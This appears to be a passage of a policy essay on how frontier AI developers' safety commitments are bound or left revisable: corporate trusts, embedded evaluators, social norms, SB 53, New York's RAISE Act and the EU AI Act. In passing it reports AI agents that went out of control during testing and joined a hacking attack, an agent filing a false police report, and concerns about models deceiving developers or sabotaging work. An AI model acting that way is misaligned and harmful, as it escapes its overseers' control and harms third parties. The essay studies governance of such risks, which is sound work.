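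Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios considers this more significant than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which seems wrong if the test is who can sue. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, the intended beneficiaries cannot sue over how directors strike the balance. Only shareholders can, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares. Concerned citizens could buy that many together, but they would be suing as owners, and the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could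 approve. At OpenAI, two attorneys general can go to court on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries.

### The trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's other structural safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single Class T share. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the company's October 2026 filing divides power between the trust, the founders and everyone else. The trust's share has no economic value and no expiry date, and the trustees use it to elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through their own company. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly all other matters, so the founders also choose the remaining directors.

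Other shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%. The filing warns investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Their votes matter mainly when the founders disagree. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, it is divided in the same proportions as the public's votes. The founders lose control once the number of them still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

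The founders' voting power is much larger than their stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, or 1.68 billion in total. Lichtenberg puts another block of 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, so the founders own roughly a tenth of it. They have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, but they will still hold the controlling vote after doing so.

This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want it to take more risks for profit, but it equally protects the founders from investors who want it to take fewer. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster came to think that people who write constitutions are usually trying to bind others, not themselves, and the founders' share fits that description. The trust is different because the founders gave someone else the power to choose most of the directors.

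Anthropic's leaders may be able to take back the power they gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's new filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The trust is still considerably harder to undo than a safety policy, since executives would need allies and a formal vote. But the founders and employees are the people the trust is supposed to check, and employees can readily side with management against a board, as OpenAI's staff did when they forced Altman's return in 2023.

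### Contracts with outsiders

A contract answers Hobbes's objection directly, because neither side can cancel it alone. Its weakness is that both sides can cancel it together.

*Example – Halden's forfeit*

Suppose Halden, the fictional developer, signs a contract with a testing institute. Halden must pay the institute $500 million if it releases a model before the institute has had thirty days to test it. Halden will wait if releasing early would earn it an extra $300 million, but not if it would earn an extra $2 billion. It could also ask the institute to waive the payment. The institute might agree because it hopes for more work from Halden or thinks this particular model is safe.

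People relying on the thirty days would have no say in the waiver, because they are not parties to the contract. How well they are protected therefore depends on who the other party is and what it wants. An attorney general who signs a memorandum with a developer at least has a public duty to enforce it. A supplier or investor may care only about being paid, and could prefer the risky release.

### Assessors inside the companies

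In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether a company was following its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now".

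METR, the nonprofit evaluator, sent the first team in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators see the confidential material and tell the public what they conclude. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require some redactions.

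METR soon used its right to disagree. Anthropic had judged in its August risk report that its models had not crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had crossed the threshold. Readers who doubted Anthropic's judgement no longer had to rely almost entirely on the company's own account, because they had a public second opinion from people who had read the private version of the report.

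The evidence behind such opinions is harder to get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe roughly what was missing, but readers have to trust METR about what the redacted evidence showed.

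OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Altman promised "employee level" access in September, but the pilot that followed "appears much more restrictive", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Two of them have explained their terms in some detail, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

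| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six staff | Agreed models, records and researchers, for six staff | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides whether to grant more |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Publication | Results of its risk assessments | Two reports, which can use what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | One report, with no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
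| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for some confidential information | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three assessors may tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce has also promised to report which access requests OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

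The rule on internal models is a serious restriction, because a developer's most powerful model is often one it has not released. If Transluce discovered that such a model was dangerous, it could not tell the public, but it could tell the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which receives the full report and can halt a release. Telling the committee may improve safety more than telling the public, which can't act on the finding, but it gives the public no control.

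Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot as voluntary but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, is doing something close to contract work.

None of the assessors can stop a company from training or releasing a model, and their access depends on the company's continued agreement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those people. That criticism appeared a month before METR's team began work. METR's willingness to contradict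 Anthropic in November is some evidence of its independence, but Anthropic can still revoke any authority METR has.

If Anthropic expelled METR, it would break a public promise and embarrass itself two months after signing a White House accord that calls for outside evaluators. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce runs out in January. The two intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, and if that never happened, Transluce would lose its access without OpenAI having to expel it.

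It is also unclear what an assessor should check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing, because developers rarely make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a required ratio, but METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same evidence and disagreed about whether a threshold had been crossed. When the standard is this unclear, a developer can loosen its practices without obviously breaking its word, and an honest assessor may be unable to prove a breach.

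### Can social norms control a developer?

All these devices leave the developer's compliance partly voluntary. Some philosophers would say this need not be a problem. *Domination and enforcement*, a reply to Pettit and other republicans, denies that freedom by definition requires a state.

On the republican view, people cannot be fully free without a state. Even if everyone behaved perfectly, people would still be physically able to hurt one another, so each would depend on the others' restraint, and only a state can protect them from that dependence. One objection is that a state cannot remove the dependence either. It would have to give people control over potential attackers that did not depend on anyone's willingness to cooperate, but a state acts through officials and citizens, who could refuse. So either relying on other people's willingness is domination, and a state does not end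 it, or it is not domination, and well-motivated people could be free without a state.

The argument also separates rules from enforcement, which *Domination and enforcement* defines as making the alternatives to obeying unavailable or so unattractive that people comply whether or not they want to. In principle, a society could have detailed rules, and even institutions for applying them to particular cases, while everyone obeyed voluntarily. A defender of safety commitments might hope for something similar in AI, with shared standards, outside assessors, and developers who accept the assessors' verdicts without a court forcing them to.

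This helps developers less than it may seem to, because the argument concerns morally ideal people. The paper concludes that the need for a state depends on facts about human motivation, which agrees with James Madison's remark that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". It shows that unenforced norms could be enough for freedom, but not that they are enough in an industry where companies compete for enormous profits.

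Pettit leaves some room for norms, since he thinks the law must define people's basic liberties but "need not be necessary in every case for defending them". But he requires that the pressure of other people's opinion be "manifestly enough" to restrain the powerful. People who merely hope it will be enough still have a reason to defer.

*The Economy of Esteem* (2004), by Pettit and the economist Geoffrey Brennan, explains how this pressure works. People want others to think well of them, and onlookers form opinions without deciding to punish anyone. Disapproval is therefore a sanction that takes little effort, and it can restrain people whom nobody would dare to confront. But it works only if onlookers can see what the powerful are doing and share a standard for judging it.

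Revisions of safety commitments are easy to see, but there seems to be no shared standard for judging them. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause had defenders as well as critics, and Google appealed to democratic leadership in AI when it dropped its pledge on weapons. Without agreement that these changes were shameful, it's not surprising that the companies suffered little visible damage. Altman's promise of employee-level access has so far brought OpenAI some critical articles, and four respected organisations still agreed to work with it on narrower terms.

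OpenAI used to make departing staff promise silence or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped this demand within about a week, without a court order, after an outcry that included its own employees. The public had a clear standard to judge the company by, since hardly anyone was prepared to defend the threat. OpenAI could also comply easily, which it could not have done if the public had demanded a long pause in training.

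The desire for esteem may do more to make developers promise things than to make them keep their promises. Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's, presumably in part because OpenAI did not want to look less careful than its rival, and that competition did produce the pilot. The evidence is incomplete, because a company that decides against weakening a commitment because it would look too bad may never tell anyone. Norms could therefore be restraining developers more than the record suggests.

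Even so, they do not meet Pettit's condition. The revisions of the past three years show that disapproval is not manifestly enough to stop a developer from loosening an important safeguard. Disapproval is also badly suited to catastrophic risks. A company that treats its workers harshly can lose its reputation and then improve, but disapproval of a company that helped cause a pandemic would come too late to protect the victims.

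### A check for the public, or a second master?

If managers need the agreement of a board or trust to revise a commitment, the public is safer than if they risk only disapproval, because the board or trust can refuse. How much safer depends on how independently its members think.

*Example – Halden's trustees*

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that Halden's managers will want to drop an important safeguard, and that they now need the consent of a group of trustees. If the trustees would consent one time in five, the yearly chance that the safeguard is dropped is 2% (0.10 × 0.20). But the trustees may rely on the managers for information and share their view of the competition. If this leads them to consent three times in five, the chance is 6%.

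A liberal who measures freedom by probability would count either figure as a gain and want to know which is more accurate. A republican would accept that it's better if two people must agree before they can harm you than if one can do it alone. But in Simpson's example, where any two of three masters could interfere with the slave, they were still masters even when all of them were kind. Halden's public is in a similar position, because it now depends on the will of two parties it doesn't control.

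Anthropic's trust is a weaker check than Halden's, because Anthropic can change its scaling policy without the trust's approval. The directors must approve changes, and the trust influences them by choosing most of the board. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the other trustees are the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One of the five seats is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees are distinguished, and some know a great deal about managing public risks, but under the rules that Anthropic described in 2023, they choose their own successors. In the same year, the lawyers John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman explained that the company and groups of long-standing shareholders could enforce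 the terms of the trust, but did not mention any such right for the public.

Republican Rome had two consuls, each of whom could block the other, but the common people wanted more protection. They won the right to elect tribunes of their own, who could veto the consuls' actions. Anthropic's trustees are more like a second consul than a tribune. They may well stop the managers from doing something reckless, and they have a stated duty to consider humanity's long-term interests, but the people whose lives are at stake did not choose them and cannot remove them.

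A developer could, for instance, let a public body appoint some of its trustees, or give people outside the company a right to take the trust to court. That would come closer to contestation than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has offered voluntarily. But if shareholders could later vote to withdraw the right, the public would again depend on their restraint.

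## Does the law take away the power to revise?

A developer can rewrite its own safety policy, and it may be able to persuade trustees, shareholders or a contractor to release it from other promises. It cannot repeal a statute. But a statute may still leave it free to change its policy, depending on which of three kinds of rule the legislature chose:

- A publication rule makes a company publish a safety policy.
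- A compliance rule makes the company follow the policy it has published.
- A content rule fixes what the policy must contain, such as a minimum level of security or a danger at which the company must stop.

A law on restaurant kitchens could likewise require owners to display a cleaning schedule, to follow the schedule they display, or to clean every night. An owner who would rather clean once a week can satisfy the publication and compliance rules by putting up a new schedule, but the content rule would still require him to clean every night.

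The other two rules still limit what a company can do. A publication rule requires it to have a policy and publish it, and a compliance rule lets someone punish a breach. Under both rules together, a company that wants to lower its standards has to do so publicly.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliated companies. The statute, reproduced by the AI law archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, so they must follow the framework as well as publish it.

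The law restricts the framework's content much less. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security, outside assessment and the risks of models that the company uses only internally, but the company chooses the approach. The law does not set any of the thresholds. It requires a company to explain how it uses outside assessors, but does not specify how much they must see or what happens if they object.

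The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a "material modification", it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval. The statute sets no standard for a good justification and, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, does not define "material modification". Since the company has 30 days to publish, it can act on a looser rule before the public knows about the change.

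*Example – Two weeks in Halden's calendar*

Suppose Halden, the fictional developer, has promised in its SB 53 framework to give outside testers thirty days with every new model. It wants to release its next model on March 12, after only ten days of testing.

In the lawful version, Halden adopts a new framework on March 1 that promises ten days of testing. It releases the model on March 12 and publishes the new framework on March 31, explaining that its competitors test for less time.

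In the unlawful version, Halden releases the model on March 12 and adopts the new framework on March 15. The old framework still required Halden to wait thirty days when it released the model, so Halden failed to comply with its own framework, and the later revision does not undo this. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

Halden broke the law in the second version only because it revised its framework two weeks later.

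Halden could still violate two other provisions even if it revised its framework first. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so Halden could not justify the change with test results it knew were wrong. The law also requires the framework to describe how the company updates it. If Halden had promised to announce changes two weeks in advance, adopting one without notice would be a violation. But Halden could abolish the notice period by giving two weeks' notice of that change.

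The compliance rule also applies only to the framework that a company publishes under the act. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote a separate document for the act, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later, it could therefore withdraw its promise to pause without violating SB 53. The act would have allowed this even if the scaling policy had been the legal framework, because Anthropic published the new text and its reasons on the day the change took effect.

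### Finding and punishing a violation

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the framework duty covers and far less for the leading developers. A company that stood to earn hundreds of millions from an early release might treat the penalty as a fee, though it would also have to consider the publicity and the chance that the state would count several violations.

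The attorney general first has to learn of a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and relies on press reports, tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Tips may have improved, because the law bars developers from punishing employees who assess or manage serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. In addition, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The public cannot demand to see these summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public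 records rules.

An early accusation under the compliance rule came in February 2026, when The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. A company that can settle an ambiguity in its own favour may not need to revise the text at all. A compliance rule also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because precise promises are easier to break.

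California's largest case against a developer relies on older laws. In his November lawsuit over the hacking of Hugging Face, Attorney General Rob Bonta claims about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a two-and-a-half-day attack, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He also claims OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI has said it is isolating its tests more strictly and monitoring them more closely.

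Bonta, the California Attorney General, alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but this may not have violated SB 53, because an internal policy is not necessarily part of a published framework. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead cites the state's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisances, which are interferences with rights that a whole community shares. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the hack also fell outside SB 53's coverage. Developers have to report an incident to the state only if it meets a narrow definition. Most of that definition requires death, injury or a realised catastrophe, and the rest covers models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.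 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, now calls the omission of such hacks a mistake.

The penalties under the unfair competition law are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by OpenAI's foundation and its corporation, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The request for a court order to end the nuisance is more important. If a judge ordered OpenAI to isolate its tests in a particular way, the order would work like a content rule for one company, and OpenAI could not revise it without going back to court.

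Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a court to halt further development. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites, among other incidents, a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. The suit is the closest that members of the public have come to contesting developers' decisions without waiting for an official to act. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, a requirement that does not apply to Bonta. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time to deal with the practice it is challenging. A person who has only been put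 at risk probably cannot meet it.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 contained a content rule that forbade developers to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it on condition that the legislature amend it, and lawmakers replaced much of the bill with text from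 California's law and dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York added a regulator, a new office in its Department of Financial Services that will oversee the act and can make rules under it. The office might eventually demand more than California does, but how far it can dictate a framework's content is untested. Illinois has also passed a law built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

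The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, regardless of their own policies. These duties apply by default to any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, fine the developer, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

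A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act. Signatories must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also write a safety framework, follow it, and not go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable.

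The companies still define most of the thresholds for unacceptable risk, so they keep a good deal of discretion. But when a signatory revises its framework, it has to send the new version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, and the office can conclude that this version no longer satisfies the act. If Halden cut its testing to ten days, it would have to be ready to show in Europe that ten days was enough, whereas in California it would only have to publish a reason.

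| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force |
| Publication rule | Yes | Yes | The framework goes to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary |
| Compliance rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign the code |
| Content rule | Subjects only | Subjects only, but a regulator can make further rules | A general duty to reduce systemic risks; companies set most thresholds |
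| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a financial services office | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion, enough to affect a decision about a release. But Europeans have to rely on their officials to use these powers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California requires developers to publish information that they must send directly to regulators under the European rules. California's law therefore lets outsiders see more of what a developer does, although the Commission has stronger powers to act on what it learns.

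### The federal government

No federal statute yet sets safety rules for frontier developers, but federal politicians have tried several times to stop the states from setting their own. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and calling for a federal law to override them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a few days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law displaces it.

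Federal agencies also have older powers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. The White House accord of September 2026 adds only voluntary commitments.

A federal override of the state laws could make the public safer or less safe, depending on what replaced them. If Congress put nothing in their place, developers could again have no policy, or ignore the one they had. If it copied SB 53 into federal law and barred the states from going further, developers nationwide would have to publish a policy and follow it, but it would be harder to pass rules on what the policy must contain. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes that outcome, and quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who admitted that SB 53 "does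 a little, not enough".

Anthropic has put forward two versions of what a federal law might contain. The first was a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

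Six weeks later, Dario Amodei offered what he calls an early outline of legislation, with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. A legislature could turn the risk assessment principle into little more than a publication rule. Speed limits would have to be content rules, because they would not slow a race between companies if each company could reset its own limit.

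The draft bill and the outline appear to differ on what should happen when evidence is unclear, as it was when METR and Anthropic disagreed about a warning threshold. Under the draft bill, a government with such evidence would probably fail to prove an imminent catastrophe, so the developer could go ahead. Under Amodei's proposed capability thresholds, the developer might have to wait until it could show matching improvements in safety. The outcome would depend heavily on who decided that a model had passed a capability threshold, a question the outline leaves to legislators.

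### When the companies help to write the rule

Developers influenced these laws before anyone drafted them. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", and it required large developers to do what several already did voluntarily. In Europe, independent experts wrote the code of practice after consulting nearly 1,000 participants, including the companies that would have to follow it.

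In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry also weakened SB 53. However, the official sponsors listed by the California Legislature were advocacy groups rather than companies, namely Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

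Legislators have good reason to consult developers, who know more than they do about how to test and secure the models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice, describes the law as an exchange in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while the government gains the means to check it. The report recommends that California use the evidence to write better rules later. This is a reasonable defence of starting without a content rule, provided that California eventually writes the better rules.

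The same report shows how small the group of experts is. One of its thirteen writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives developers' incident reports, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The report discloses all these moves, and they don't show that anyone's advice was slanted, but the people who interpret the law, those who obey it and those who advise both are often former colleagues.

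For a republican, it matters less who first proposed a rule than who can change it afterwards. If Anthropic drafted a strict law and Congress passed it, the law would bind Anthropic and its competitors even if Anthropic later changed its mind. That would be real self-binding, with the state in the place of Ulysses's crew. The danger is that a company will use its influence to leave itself a way out, such as a vague threshold or a burden of proof that the government can rarely meet. The company would then keep much of its discretion and could still say it was obeying the law.

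Citizens are also supposed to share control of the law equally. A company that can circulate a confidential bill in Congress has far more influence than a voter who learns about it from a leak. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft after critics read it, but the critics could object only because someone had given the text to a journalist.

### Can the state become the master?

A government strong enough to control a frontier developer might dominate people itself. Republicans worried about this before they worried about companies, because the master they most often had in mind was a king. Pettit still wants a state, because he thinks good laws protect people from one another "just by being there", much as antibodies make a person immune. But the state's own power then needs a check, and he distinguishes three forms of check.

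A state has *corralling* power if it can keep people inside its borders against their will. A constitutional right to leave would prevent this. It has *discriminatory* power if it can treat one person worse than another in the same position. Pettit's remedy for this is the rule of law, which requires general and stable rules that officials apply uniformly, and independent judges to make sure they do. A state with neither power would still have *discretionary* power if it could impose whatever general laws it liked. To control that power, citizens need elections and the ability to contest decisions in the courts, the media and the streets.

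Discriminatory power is the most obvious danger in regulating AI. Suppose an official could block any model he considered unsafe. He could hold up a developer whose chatbot had embarrassed the government and approve a friendlier rival's model with the same safeguards. The developer's owners would lose money, and the public could not tell whether a decision was about safety. A published threshold that applied to every company, with a right of appeal to a court, would make this much harder to do.

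This remedy is in some tension with the need to keep up with the technology. A threshold in a statute is hard for an official to abuse, but it may be out of date within a year. A regulator like New York's new office can update its rules more quickly because the legislature has given it discretion. Republicans distrust that discretion, but they need not oppose it. A decision can pass Pettit's "tough luck" test even if some officials were hostile, as long as the proper procedure would have led to the same result without their hostility. A regulator that published its proposals, answered objections and had to defend its reasons in court would have a fair chance of passing. The test applies to both sides, so it should satisfy both a developer who thinks a rule is too strict and a resident who thinks it permits too much risk.

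None of the state laws does much to control how governments use AI, so they offer little protection to someone who fears an overreaching state more than a careless company. SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, though California could hardly have regulated the federal government anyway.

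A legislature can also revise its own laws, so Hobbes's remark about the sovereign who can free himself by repeal applies to California too. But Californians can vote out legislators who repeal SB 53, while they have no vote on Halden's board. Pettit's answer depends on voters actually having that control. If a few companies could reliably get the laws they wanted, the public would again depend on the companies' restraint, though less visibly.

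### People who have no vote

Pettit's account of a properly controlled state concerns its relations with its citizens. He leaves relations with outsiders mostly to a separate theory of international relations, and says here only that a state does not dominate people in any straightforward sense by refusing them entry. AI risk makes this gap more serious, because an engineered virus could spread from any country to all the others.

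People outside California do benefit from SB 53. Anyone can read the frameworks that developers must publish online, and the statute lets "a member of the public" report a critical safety incident without requiring that person to live in California. But the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, while it can choose whether to review those from the public. Only the attorney general can act on a violation, and he answers to California's voters.

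A voter in Ohio has no vote in California, but she helps elect the Congress that could override California's law. Supporters of a federal standard can fairly argue that one state's voters should not govern a risk to the whole country. The Ohio voter would gain control from a federal law that set its own standards, but not from one that only abolished California's.

Europeans have more control over American developers than other foreigners do, because the AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the European market, wherever it is based. That control depends on the size of the market. Nigeria could pass an identical law, but a developer might withdraw from the country, and Nigerians would still be exposed to whatever its models did elsewhere.

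An international agreement could give people in smaller countries some control through their own governments, but little of that kind exists so far. Amodei's essay welcomes a hotline that the United States and China have agreed to set up for reporting AI incidents. It may help those two governments avoid a disaster, but it gives other governments no say. A strict American law would be worth having because a developer could no longer remove the protection by itself. Americans could still withdraw it, though, so people in most of the world, such as Nigerians, would depend on the goodwill of American voters and officials rather than that of a company.

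## Is it better for developers to remain free to revise?

A developer can't repeal a law that limits it, even if the law turns out to be a mistake. Some people therefore think developers should keep the power to change their own safety commitments, at least for now. They argue that nobody yet knows enough to write lasting rules, and that a careful company bound by a strict rule could lose its lead to a careless one.

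### Learning from mistakes

When Anthropic wrote its scaling policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. Anthropic noted that by the time it rewrote the policy in 2026, models could browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions on their own, and that each new ability had brought new risks. Rules fixed in 2023 would have been written for models without these abilities.

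Amodei's views have changed in a similar way. In September 2026 he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for a slowdown but dismissed a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause as premature. He thought the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about the danger. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, he wrote that studying them was like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind about slowing down partly because AI systems had begun to improve their successors and partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

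A fixed rule can also outlive its usefulness. If a 2023 law had required quick tests of biological knowledge, developers would still have to run them, although the results now reveal little about how dangerous a model is. Staff would have less time for better tests. Engineers who think a rule is pointless may also follow its wording and ignore its purpose.

Strict rules can distort a company's judgement too. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. GovAI reports that this gave the company an incentive not to declare a crossing, which was one of the reasons it rewrote the policy.

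Since version 2.0, the policy had also included an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. GovAI's researchers therefore think the company had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, and so fall behind its competitors. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

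These are good reasons to let a safety policy change. But version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy shows the risk of letting a company make changes without justifying them. GovAI notes that Anthropic added sabotage by its own models to the dangers the policy covers, and removed radiological and nuclear weapons without explaining why. The removal may have been as sensible as the addition, but outsiders can't assess Anthropic's reasons for it because the company didn't give any.

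### When stopping alone makes things worse

Whether a careful developer makes the public less safe by stopping alone depends on how its rivals respond.

*Example – Halden and Brask*

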